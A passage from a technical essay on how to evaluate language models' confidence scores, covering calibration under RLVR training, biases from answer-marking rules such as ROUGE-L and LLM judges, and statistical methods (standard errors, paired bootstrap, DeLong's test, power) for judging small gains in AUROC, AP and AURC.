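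Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. The RLVR model gave nearly every HotpotQA answer a confidence close to 100%. A model that always gives 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 matches its error rate of 37%. Its ECE fell from 0.53 because it made fewer mistakes, but its confidence contained almost no information about which answers were wrong.

Higher accuracy can also inflate a reported gain in ranking. Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved ranking on GSM8K by 33% on average, but that figure combines AUROC with AUPRC and the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, both of which rise with accuracy. For the smaller Llama model, reasoning raised accuracy from about 3.5% to 6.5%. EigV's AUPRC more than doubled, from 0.055 to 0.136, while its AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.670.

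AUROC rose sharply for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, from 0.520 to 0.876 for EigV with Qwen3-4B. However, that model got only about 4% of the problems right when it answered directly. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no score could be expected to identify. The rise therefore reflects both better ranking and a much easier ranking task.

A third possible cause works in the opposite direction, because reasoning may fix the errors that are easiest to detect and leave the hard ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of its 40 errors, 20 are careless slips with very low confidence, and 20 are misconceptions with the same range of confidence as the right answers. Right answers always outrank the slips and outrank the misconceptions half the time, so AUROC is 0.75. If reasoning turns every slip into a confident right answer, accuracy rises to 80% and AURC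 improves from about 0.27 to 0.20. But AUROC falls to 0.50, even though the model's confidence in its other answers hasn't changed.

This surely happens to some extent, but it doesn't explain the fall under RLVR. If the remaining errors had been impossible to detect, every score would have done badly on them, but the token probability of the same HotpotQA answers had an AUROC of 0.72, and a classifier reached 0.78 on mathematics. The model's stated confidence had lost information that these other scores still contained. Harder errors also can't easily explain why EigV improved on TriviaQA while P(True) got worse.

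The type of reasoning may explain much of the remaining difference. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved when models explored alternatives and went back to check their work, and worsened when the researchers removed those parts of the reasoning. RLVR's HotpotQA responses averaged only 92 tokens, which leaves little room to do either. Simply asking models to analyze their uncertainty had little effect in either study, and lowered RLVR's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

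Long reasoning seems to improve how well a model's stated confidence ranks its answers, usually modestly, but training with a reward for correctness alone can make stated confidence useless. A better test would compare confidence with and without reasoning on the questions that the model answers the same way in both cases, so that the errors are the same.

### Would stronger models give the same results?

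None of these studies establishes which method best ranks the answers of a late-2026 frontier model. The training experiments used 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reasoning models in the other studies were mostly open models from 2025 with at most 33 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues included leading commercial models such as GPT-4.1, but only those available by spring 2025.

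Some evidence suggests that this order could change with larger models. On GSM8K with reasoning, the AUROC of the stated percentage was 0.575 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.727 for Qwen3-4B, while EigV stayed at about 0.88, but two small models are weak evidence of a trend. Tao and colleagues also found that stated numbers and token probabilities generally ranked answers better in larger models, although the gains levelled off. If stated confidence keeps improving, repeated sampling may become harder to justify at ten times the computation.

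The older tests are also too easy to show which method ranks answers best. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model that gets 99% right makes only about 13 errors, and ranking two or three of those errors differently could change which method comes first. A useful comparison of today's best models would need problems on which they still make hundreds of mistakes.

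## Can the way answers are marked change which method wins?

Every ranking metric needs each answer to be labeled right or wrong. In most evaluations a program assigns these labels, and its mistakes can make a worse confidence method rank above a better one, even when the answers and confidence scores stay the same.

An exact checker tests the answer itself, for example by comparing two numbers or running code against a set of tests. A judge is another language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and checks whether the two answers match. A text-overlap rule only compares words. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest list of words that appear in the same order in both answers, with gaps allowed. It doubles the length of this list and divides by the total number of words in the two answers. The model's answer counts as right if the result reaches a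 threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

Here is how ROUGE-L would mark four answers when the reference is "Thomas Jefferson":

| Answer | ROUGE-L | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 1.00 | right | right |
| The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson | 0.33 | right | wrong |
| The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson, who took office in 1801 | 0.24 | wrong | wrong |
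| Thomas Johnson | 0.50 | right | right |

The third answer fails because it is long, and the fourth passes because the first name matches. Some overlap rules can reject a perfect answer. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the usual implementation of one such rule, BLEU, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the question sets they examined have one or two words.

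### Random errors

Suppose a judge gives the wrong label with probability p, regardless of the question or the confidence score. AUROC compares an answer marked right with an answer marked wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common, both labels are correct with probability (1 − p)², and the two answers are then in the right order with probability AUROC. Both labels are wrong with probability p², which turns AUROC into 1 − AUROC. Otherwise exactly one label is wrong, so the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and their order is a coin toss. Adding these cases gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

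measured AUROC = AUROC × (1 − p)² + (1 − AUROC) × p² + p(1 − p) = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.05, two methods with true AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.780 would score 0.770 and 0.752. The gap shrinks from 0.020 to 0.018, but the better method still comes first.

The damage is greater when the model is accurate. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula that works at any accuracy:

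measured AUROC = AUROC × (1 − α − β) + (α + β)/2,

where α is the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and β is the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the judge mislabels 5% of the answers at random. It marks 45 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Of the 140 answers marked wrong, 45 are therefore right, so β is 0.32. The gap of 0.020 shrinks to 0.013, compared with 0.017 for a model that gets 75% right.

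AURC follows the simpler formula at any accuracy, because random marking errors change the expected error rate in the same way at every level of coverage. But on a large set of questions, the measured AP depends on both the true AP and the true AURC, so these errors can reverse the order of two methods that are almost tied on AP.

### Errors that favour one method

Marking errors do more harm when they are related to the confidence score. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. An overlap rule marks every long answer wrong but marks short answers accurately. One method gives short answers high confidence and long answers low confidence. Another can actually detect errors, and its confidence is unrelated to length.

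| Confidence score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of the answer | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Useful score unrelated to length | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The worthless method wins by a wide margin, and testing more questions wouldn't help.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in real evaluations. The researchers tested eight scoring methods under seven kinds of marking rule, using four models and four question sets. The probability of the whole answer had a rank correlation of −0.9 with the answer's length. ROUGE-L marks also fell with length, with correlations from −0.5 to −0.7 depending on the threshold. The judge's marks had about zero correlation with length. When the researchers used length as an uncertainty score, it was competitive with established methods under text-overlap marking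 but came last when the judge marked the answers.

A trained classifier can learn the same bias. The output of a classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while the output of one trained on the judge's labels had no correlation with length. The first classifier had apparently learned ROUGE-L's bias toward short answers.

Four people also marked each of 450 answers. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as their agreement with each other. Their agreement with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 was only about 0.2. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a judge, but warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the scoring method. For example, a model that has learned something false may give a wrong answer a high P(True) and then mark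 that answer right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the order can change. These are AUROC values for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions from Google searches:

| Scoring method | ROUGE-L marking | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
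| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, falls from third to fifth. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, but that is relative to the lower value; relative to the ROUGE-L result, the drop is 31%. The changes are smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity's AUROC on TriviaQA rises when the judge marks the answers.

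Length can be a real signal of error, though, and wrong answers did tend to be longer in the same study. When Mistral-7B's prompt included five worked examples, the average length of its sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 under the judge, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. This conflicts with the poor result for length in Santilli and colleagues' study, perhaps because the prompts were different. To show bias, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the marking errors depend on length, not just whether confidence does.

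### Choosing a marking rule to suit a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent performance by choosing the marking rule. They compared 14 scoring methods on several combinations of model and question set, and counted how often each method ranked in the top three. They counted this in two ways. The reference count averages over several judges, and the second uses whichever marking rule helps that method most.

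| Scoring method | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |

Perplexity goes from one of the weaker methods to one of the top three in almost half of the tests. The exact increases are uncertain because some of the shares can't be based on the same number of tests. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has chosen a marking rule to favor a method, but a researcher who tries several common rules and reports the one with the clearest result could do so unintentionally.

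### Averaging over judges

A judge's labels can also change with its model, its prompt and the randomness in its replies. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, so an unlucky choice of judge could easily hide a difference of a few points between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

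The halving is less informative than it seems, because the researchers estimated it by repeatedly drawing from a fixed set of 14 judge results, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. The useful finding is the size of the spread, 0.04. Averaging reduces the effect of differences between judges but not of mistakes they share, such as those caused by a wrong reference answer. Still, judging for the whole study cost only about $40.

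Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest summarising results across settings with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two scoring methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. Every method starts at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning in a given setting. Combining results this way makes it harder to argue for a method from one favourable dataset. However, a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, and a marking bias that affects every dataset also affects the ratings.

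### Exact checkers on reasoning benchmarks

Mathematics and code seem to avoid the problem because a program can check the result. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend such tasks. They used code with unit tests and writing tasks with strict rules, such as a required word count. On the writing tasks, only the largest judge models, given an adapted prompt, ranked the scoring methods in anything like the same order as the exact checker.

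Mathematics is hard to check automatically because a program has to find the final answer in a long response and recognise equivalent forms. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples of checkers that reject "f(x)=2x" when the reference answer has extra spaces, or "∞" when the reference has "+∞". The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even Math-Verify, the checker Skywork's developers chose, can fail on unusual formatting or problems with several answers.

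These checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), three of them rejected between 5% and 22% of the answers that GPT-4o had labelled right across four mathematics datasets. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) puts average recall, the share of right answers accepted, at 0.86 to 0.93 for mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 for general science. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22% of 50,000 answers from many subjects that a Gemini judge had marked right. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that the method of extracting answers can by itself change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

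Even if the checker rejects only 10% of right answers, the effect is large for an accurate model. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, the checker marks 90 of those wrong along with the 100 real errors, so nearly half of the answers marked wrong are right. If the rejections are random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.66, and a gap of 0.020 between two methods shrinks to about 0.011.

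The rejections may also favour one scoring method. If agreement among samples relies on the same extraction program as the marking, samples whose answers the program can't find may count as disagreement. This lowers confidence in an answer that the program is also likely to mark wrong, so agreement gets credit for predicting extraction failures. If the model instead writes every sample in the same unsupported format, agreement is high but the answer is still marked wrong, so the method is penalised even when the answer is correct. An evaluator can reduce both problems by sending every rejected or unreadable answer to a judge and reporting extraction failures separately.

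### Wrong reference answers

No checker can fix a wrong reference answer or a badly written question. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues looked for such faults in samples from 15 popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K was faulty, and on most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or references explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. The true number of faults may be higher, because the method misses any fault where all the models agree with the reference.

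For a model that gets 99% of GSM8K right, most of the 13 or so remaining errors could therefore be faults in the benchmark. If a reference answer is wrong, a model's confident right answer is marked as an error, which makes a good confidence score look bad. If System A's most confident answer was wrongly marked this way, correcting that one mark would raise its AP from 0.735 to 1. An ambiguous question can have the opposite effect, because a model's samples may disagree about its meaning, and the resulting low confidence then looks like successful error detection.

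Disagreement between judges helps to find these faults. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged form of "wild cat".

A human audit should also include a random sample of answers, with the confidence scores hidden from the checkers. Checking only a method's most confident errors would bias the result, because every correction would improve that method's ranking. With a random sample, the evaluator can compare how often high-confidence and low-confidence answers are marked incorrectly, separately for right and wrong answers and for each scoring method. Similar rates would suggest that the marking errors mostly shrink the gaps between methods, while very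 different rates would put the methods' order in doubt.

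## When is a small gain in a ranking metric meaningful?

Suppose a new scoring method raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.76 on 500 answers. The gain might come from the particular questions in the test and disappear on another 500. It might also be real but too small to matter to anyone who uses the scores. These possibilities need separate checks, because testing more questions can show that a gain is real but not that it is large enough to be useful.

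### Where the noise comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population, so another draw would have given somewhat different results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in how a model generates its answers. A model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so the correctness label can change as well as the confidence score. Methods that measure agreement among samples have an extra source of noise, because a fresh set of samples can give the same answer a different score.

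Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test would show no variation, but the two-question lead is still too small to show which model is better.

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise in the accuracy of more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models in a pair answered the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging over repeated answers helped a lot. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, if two models each solve about half and the evaluator ignores that they faced the same problems, their accuracies must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers to each one reduces this to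 between 2 and 4 points. Wang measured only accuracy, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may be different for AP or AUROC.

For a ranking metric, averaging means repeating the whole evaluation and taking the mean of the resulting APs or AUROCs. Giving an agreement score 100 samples per question instead of 10 creates a better scoring method that takes more compute, rather than averaging the results of the original one. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because this changes the behaviour under test. Lowering it would be especially unhelpful for agreement scores, which need the samples to vary.

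Methods that train a model, such as R-Tuning and RLCR, have a third source of noise. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a different random seed produces a different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that significant differences were more common than expected by chance on one test and less common on another. Testing on many questions can therefore show that two trained models differ, but showing that the training method caused the difference takes several training runs.

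### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the method would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For AUROC, a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives a good approximation:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W).

Here A is the AUROC, and R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both outrank a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random right answer outranks two random wrong ones. If only the AUROC is known, the usual approximations are Q₁ ≈ A/(2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A²/(1 + A).

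With 300 right answers, 200 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The numerator is 0.19 + 11.21 + 15.99 = 27.39, and dividing it by 60,000 gives 0.000457. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.021. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.71 to 0.79.

The standard error depends mostly on how many answers have the rarer label. If only 25 of the 500 answers are wrong, it rises to 0.041. For a model that makes 13 errors on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, it is 0.054, even though the test is much larger.

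AP needs a different formula. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, start by writing it as

AP = Σ pₖ × aPₖ / [aPₖ + (1 − a)Qₖ],

where a is accuracy and pₖ is the share of right answers that have the k-th highest score. Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of right answers and of wrong answers with at least that score. A finite test only estimates these quantities. Su and colleagues work out how much AP changes when each of them changes, and combine their sampling errors into one variance. For a possible blood marker of prostate cancer, tested on 83 patients and 82 healthy people, AP was 0.878. The formula gave a standard error of 0.0345, and resampling the data gave 0.0344.

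For AURC, the weights that Zhou and colleagues derive lead to a useful rule of thumb. On a large test, an error has weight −ln c, where c is the share of answers ranked at or above it. These weights average 1, and their squares average 2. If the ranking is close to random and the error rate is e, the standard error of AURC on n questions is therefore about

√(2e(1 − e)/n),

which is 1.4 times the standard error of the error rate itself. Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of AURC is slightly biased on small tests, so it is best to compare methods on the same number of questions.

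### Comparing two methods on the same answers

If two methods score the same answers, an unusually easy set of errors will probably help both of them. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates across different draws of questions. In the example, both standard errors are about 0.021. If ρ is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.0135. The 95% interval for a gain of 0.01 then runs from −0.016 to 0.036. It includes zero, but it also includes gains more than three times as large as the measured one, so this test can't show whether the new method helps.

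Published tables usually don't include enough information to calculate ρ. Su and colleagues faced this problem when they compared film and digital mammography, which had APs of 0.166 and 0.144 for detecting breast cancer. Each AP had a standard error of about 0.02, but the available data didn't show which film and digital scores belonged to the same patient. The standard error of the difference would be 0.020 if ρ were 0.5 and 0.009 if it were 0.9. The gap of 0.022 could therefore be about one standard error or more than two.

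Someone who has the label and both scores for every question doesn't need to know ρ, because a paired bootstrap measures the variation in the difference directly:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute AP for both methods on this set and record the difference.
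3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the differences and take the middle 95% as the interval.

Of five answers in an invented example, 1, 2 and 4 are right, and 3 and 5 are wrong. Method X ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and Method Y ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, 5.

| Questions in the set | AP, Method X | AP, Method Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (original) | 0.917 | 0.639 | 0.278 |
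| 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0.750 | 0.417 | 0.333 |

Method X's lead disappears when the draw leaves out question 3. Both methods have to be scored on the same draws, because separate draws would lose the benefit of pairing and usually make the interval too wide. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for average accuracy, where a simple formula works, but AP is complicated enough to justify it.

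Related questions need to be drawn together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the grouping and only 0.44 when ignoring it. Similarly, when an evaluator pools several models' answers to the same questions, each draw should select a question together with all of its answers.

DeLong's test, from 1988, does the same job for AUROC without random draws. For each right answer, it finds the share of wrong answers that rank below it. For each wrong answer, it finds the share of right answers that rank above it. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. To compare two methods, the test subtracts one method's share from the other's for every answer, then estimates the variance of the gap as

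(variance of the differences for right answers)/R + (variance of the differences for wrong answers)/W.

In the five-answer example, the differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the right answers and 0.67 and 0 for the wrong ones. Both sets average 0.33, which is the gap between Method X's AUROC of 0.83 and Method Y's 0.50. The standard error is 0.37, which is larger than the gap. Five answers are far too few for the test, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands. The standard version of the test treats answers as independent, so it isn't suitable for grouped questions.

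### How many questions a small gain needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gain of a given size if the gain is real. To have 80% power at the 5% significance level, the gain must be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a gain of 0.01 in the example would take about

500 × (2.8 × 0.0135 / 0.01)² ≈ 7,200 questions.

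The answer depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference, 500 questions | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Questions needed to detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 36,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.060 | 18,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 7,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 1,800 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for two variants of one method, but it can be much lower for methods that work differently. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the length-adjusted probability of the chosen option on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. P(True) raised AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886, and the paired bootstrap interval for the gain was 0.293 to 0.369. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of the same width for two uncorrelated estimates. Pairing therefore barely narrowed the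 interval here, but the gain was large enough to be clear without it.

By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference in accuracy between two models has about the same standard error as one model's score, which implies a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores. Under that correlation and some other convenient assumptions, Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a gap of 3 percentage points in accuracy. Sampling several answers per question can help when a test has few questions. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

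The same arithmetic applies to RLSR, the training method that uses AURC as a reward. Its AURC on mathematics was 0.24, against 0.26 for RLCR, with an error rate of roughly 27%. If the test had 2,000 questions, each AURC would have a standard error of about 0.014. If the two AURCs had a correlation of 0.5, their difference would have the same standard error, so the lead of 0.02 could easily be noise. RLSR's lead of 0.07 on HotpotQA would be more than four standard errors on a test of that size, but a single training run for each method would still leave doubt about whether the method caused it.

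### Intervals in recent papers

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scoring methods on seven datasets, each with at most 200 questions. On 200 finance and law questions, the best method had an AUROC of 0.746, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.82. The best method from a different family had an AUROC of 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81).

Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good, because each interval includes noise that both methods share. But here each score has a standard error of about 0.038. Even if the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, their difference would have a standard error of 0.017, which is larger than the gap of 0.011.

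Some of the rankings in this study depended on how the AUROC was calculated. The researchers split each dataset into five parts and tested their classifiers on each part after training them on the other four. They then either averaged the five AUROCs or pooled all the predictions and computed one. On the smallest dataset, with 30 questions, averaging put one method first at 0.731, but pooling lowered its score to 0.688 and put another first at 0.728. On two larger datasets, variants within the same family swapped places over differences of about 0.001. A leaderboard that shows three decimal places and bolds the highest score would hide how arbitrary these results are.

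The intervals also don't include the variation that new training data would cause, because they come from resampling finished predictions without retraining the classifiers.

Large gaps are much easier to judge. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to read an answer and predict whether it is right. Its AUROC on 1,953 answers was 0.863, compared with 0.649 for the best of the ordinary methods tested on the full set. The intervals, 0.847 to 0.879 and 0.624 to 0.673, are far apart, and DeLong's test confirmed the difference.

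### Many comparisons

A 5% significance test wrongly finds a difference about once in every 20 comparisons of equally good methods. *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark from Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), covers 16 scoring methods, 17 datasets and four main models. Comparing every pair of methods in every setting would take 8,160 tests, of which about 400 would be significant even if all the methods were equally good.

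Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared all 36 pairs of nine models from 2024 or earlier, using their published MMLU accuracies. The study applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were no longer significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points on a test with 14,042 questions. By a standard calculation, each would have been significant at the 5% level without the correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so the comparison couldn't be paired, and a paired test might separate some of these models.

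Choosing the method with the highest score also exaggerates how good it is. Suppose 16 equally good methods are tested on the 500 answers from the earlier example, and any two of their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The highest estimate would be about 0.017 above their true AUROC on average, which is larger than many gains papers report as progress. Testing the chosen method on new questions removes the exaggeration.

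Weak results are more convincing when they agree across settings, but only if the settings are reasonably independent. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) check whether a model's direct answer to a question matches the answer it reaches through smaller questions. With frontier reasoning models, adding this check improved selective prediction in all 16 comparisons, and the interval for the gain excluded zero in 12 of them. Sixteen positive results would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they reuse a few datasets across different sampling budgets and two closely related metrics, so one lucky dataset could account for several of the gains. The 12 intervals that exclude zero are stronger evidence than the fact that all 16 gains were positive.

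### Tuning on the test questions

Many scoring methods have settings, such as the prompt, the number of samples or the rule for grouping similar answers. If a researcher tries several settings on the test questions and reports the best, part of the gain comes from fitting the noise in those questions. A bootstrap on the chosen setting won't reveal this, because it treats the choice as fixed.

Pawar and colleagues tested 15 combinations of two settings. The average AUROC of one family of methods ranged from 0.472 to 0.640 on HotpotQA and from 0.675 to 0.747 on SQuAD. Some of this variation reflects real differences between settings, but it also shows how much room there is to select a flattering result. The researchers chose the grouping threshold on separate questions, which is the right precaution.

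Researchers have similar freedom in choosing prompts. Phalod tried two versions of the P(True) prompt with Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.620 with one prompt and 0.548 with the other, compared with 0.611 for the option probability. Reporting only the better prompt would have made a mixed result look like a small gain for P(True).

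The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. If a researcher tries 15 settings for the new method and runs the baseline with its defaults, the comparison partly measures the effect of tuning. When there are too few questions to set some aside for tuning, an evaluator can use cross-validation and choose the settings afresh from the training data in each split, so that no test answer influences the settings used to score it.

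### What a real gain is worth

If the methods being compared produce different answers, the first thing to check is whether accuracy alone explains the change in AP. For the invented method that ranks half of the right answers first, raising accuracy from 60% to 62% raises AP from 0.862 to 0.870. A simple correction is to use the same value of a for both methods in Su and colleagues' formula, so that any remaining gap comes from the ranking.

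If AP rises but AUROC doesn't, the improvement may be limited to the top of the ranking, or it may come from higher accuracy or from how ties are handled.

Neither metric shows what users would gain. That requires an operating point. Suppose the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread. On 500 answers with 60% accuracy, raising AUROC from 0.75 to 0.76 would have these effects:

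| | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 250 most confident answers | 56 | 54 |
| Questions answered at a 20% error rate | 209 | 222 |
| Right answers among those | 167 | 178 |

Two fewer errors in 250 answers would be hard to notice. But a company that handles a million similar questions a month could answer about 26,000 more of them at the same error rate. That might well justify changing methods, though probably not using ten times as much computation on every question. The value of a gain therefore depends on how many questions the system handles and how much computation the new method needs, and a significance test doesn't measure either.

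Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so an evaluator should directly measure the error rate and the share of questions answered. On TruthfulQA, P(True) raised Phalod's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.073, with an interval of 0.020 to 0.129, so the gain is probably real. When the model answered 80% of the questions, its error rate fell from 44.4% to 39.5%. But the scores were still useless for a user who could accept at most 20% errors, because the share of questions the model could answer within that limit rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

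A much larger gain in AUROC can also come with more errors. On ARC-Challenge, the same model had an AUROC of 0.886 with P(True) and 0.753 with the unadjusted probability of the chosen option. Yet at 80% coverage, the error rate was 27.1% with P(True) and 23.5% with the option probability. The answers chosen by option probability also differed from those chosen with P(True), and more of them were right. At a 10% error rate, P(True) did better, allowing the model to answer 46% of the questions instead of 33%. Results like these are common when risk-coverage curves cross, so an evaluator should choose the coverage or error limit before looking at the results.

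Operating points are noisy too. An error rate of 22.5% among 250 accepted answers has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, more than three times the improvement in the table. A paired bootstrap can give an interval for the change in errors, as it does for AP. None of these intervals account for mistakes in marking answers right or wrong.

### R-Tuning's gap of 0.34 points

On in-domain ParaRel questions with OpenLLaMA-3B, R-Tuning had an AP of 93.23 and ordinary fine-tuning had 92.89. The test had 5,584 questions, so even a gap this small could be meaningful.

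Applying Su and colleagues' method to a smooth ranking with the same accuracy and AP gives each score a standard error of about 0.3 points. The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the two scores had a correlation above roughly 0.8. Two separately trained models give different answers, so the correlation may well be lower. If it were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, only slightly smaller than the gap.

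R-Tuning was also ahead by 0.32 and 0.44 points with the two larger models on the same questions. This makes a real effect somewhat more likely, but the three results share their test questions and training data. On ParaRel questions from other subject areas, the gap between the methods ranged from −3.47 to +13.18 points. A range that wide suggests that the results depend heavily on the model and perhaps on the training run, so the 0.34-point gain may not be reliable.

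Calculating a paired confidence interval for the gap would require both models' correctness labels and confidence scores for every question. Even if the gap is real, slightly higher accuracy could explain it. The R-Tuning model's overall accuracy would show how much of the gap comes from better answers, and AUROC would help separate ranking quality from accuracy. Several training runs would show whether the gap comes from the method or from variation between runs.

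A gain of 0.34 points in precision would probably have modest practical value. If it were spread evenly across the ranking, a user who accepted the most confident half of the answers would see nine or ten fewer errors among 2,792 answers. This result is best read as neither supporting nor counting against R-Tuning. The gains of 10 points or more with LLaMA-13B are far too large for the choice of questions to explain, but they also need to be checked with repeated training runs.

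### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims a small gain in a ranking metric should report:

- the number of right and wrong answers for each method
- the difference between the methods, with a paired 95% interval that keeps related questions together
- the number of repeated answers and training runs, and how much the results varied between them
- every method, prompt and setting tried, and which questions the researchers used to choose among them
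- both AP and AUROC, with AP recalculated at a common accuracy if the answers differ
- the change in errors at a fixed coverage, or in coverage at a fixed error rate, with an interval
- the label and confidence scores for every question, so that others can repeat the comparison
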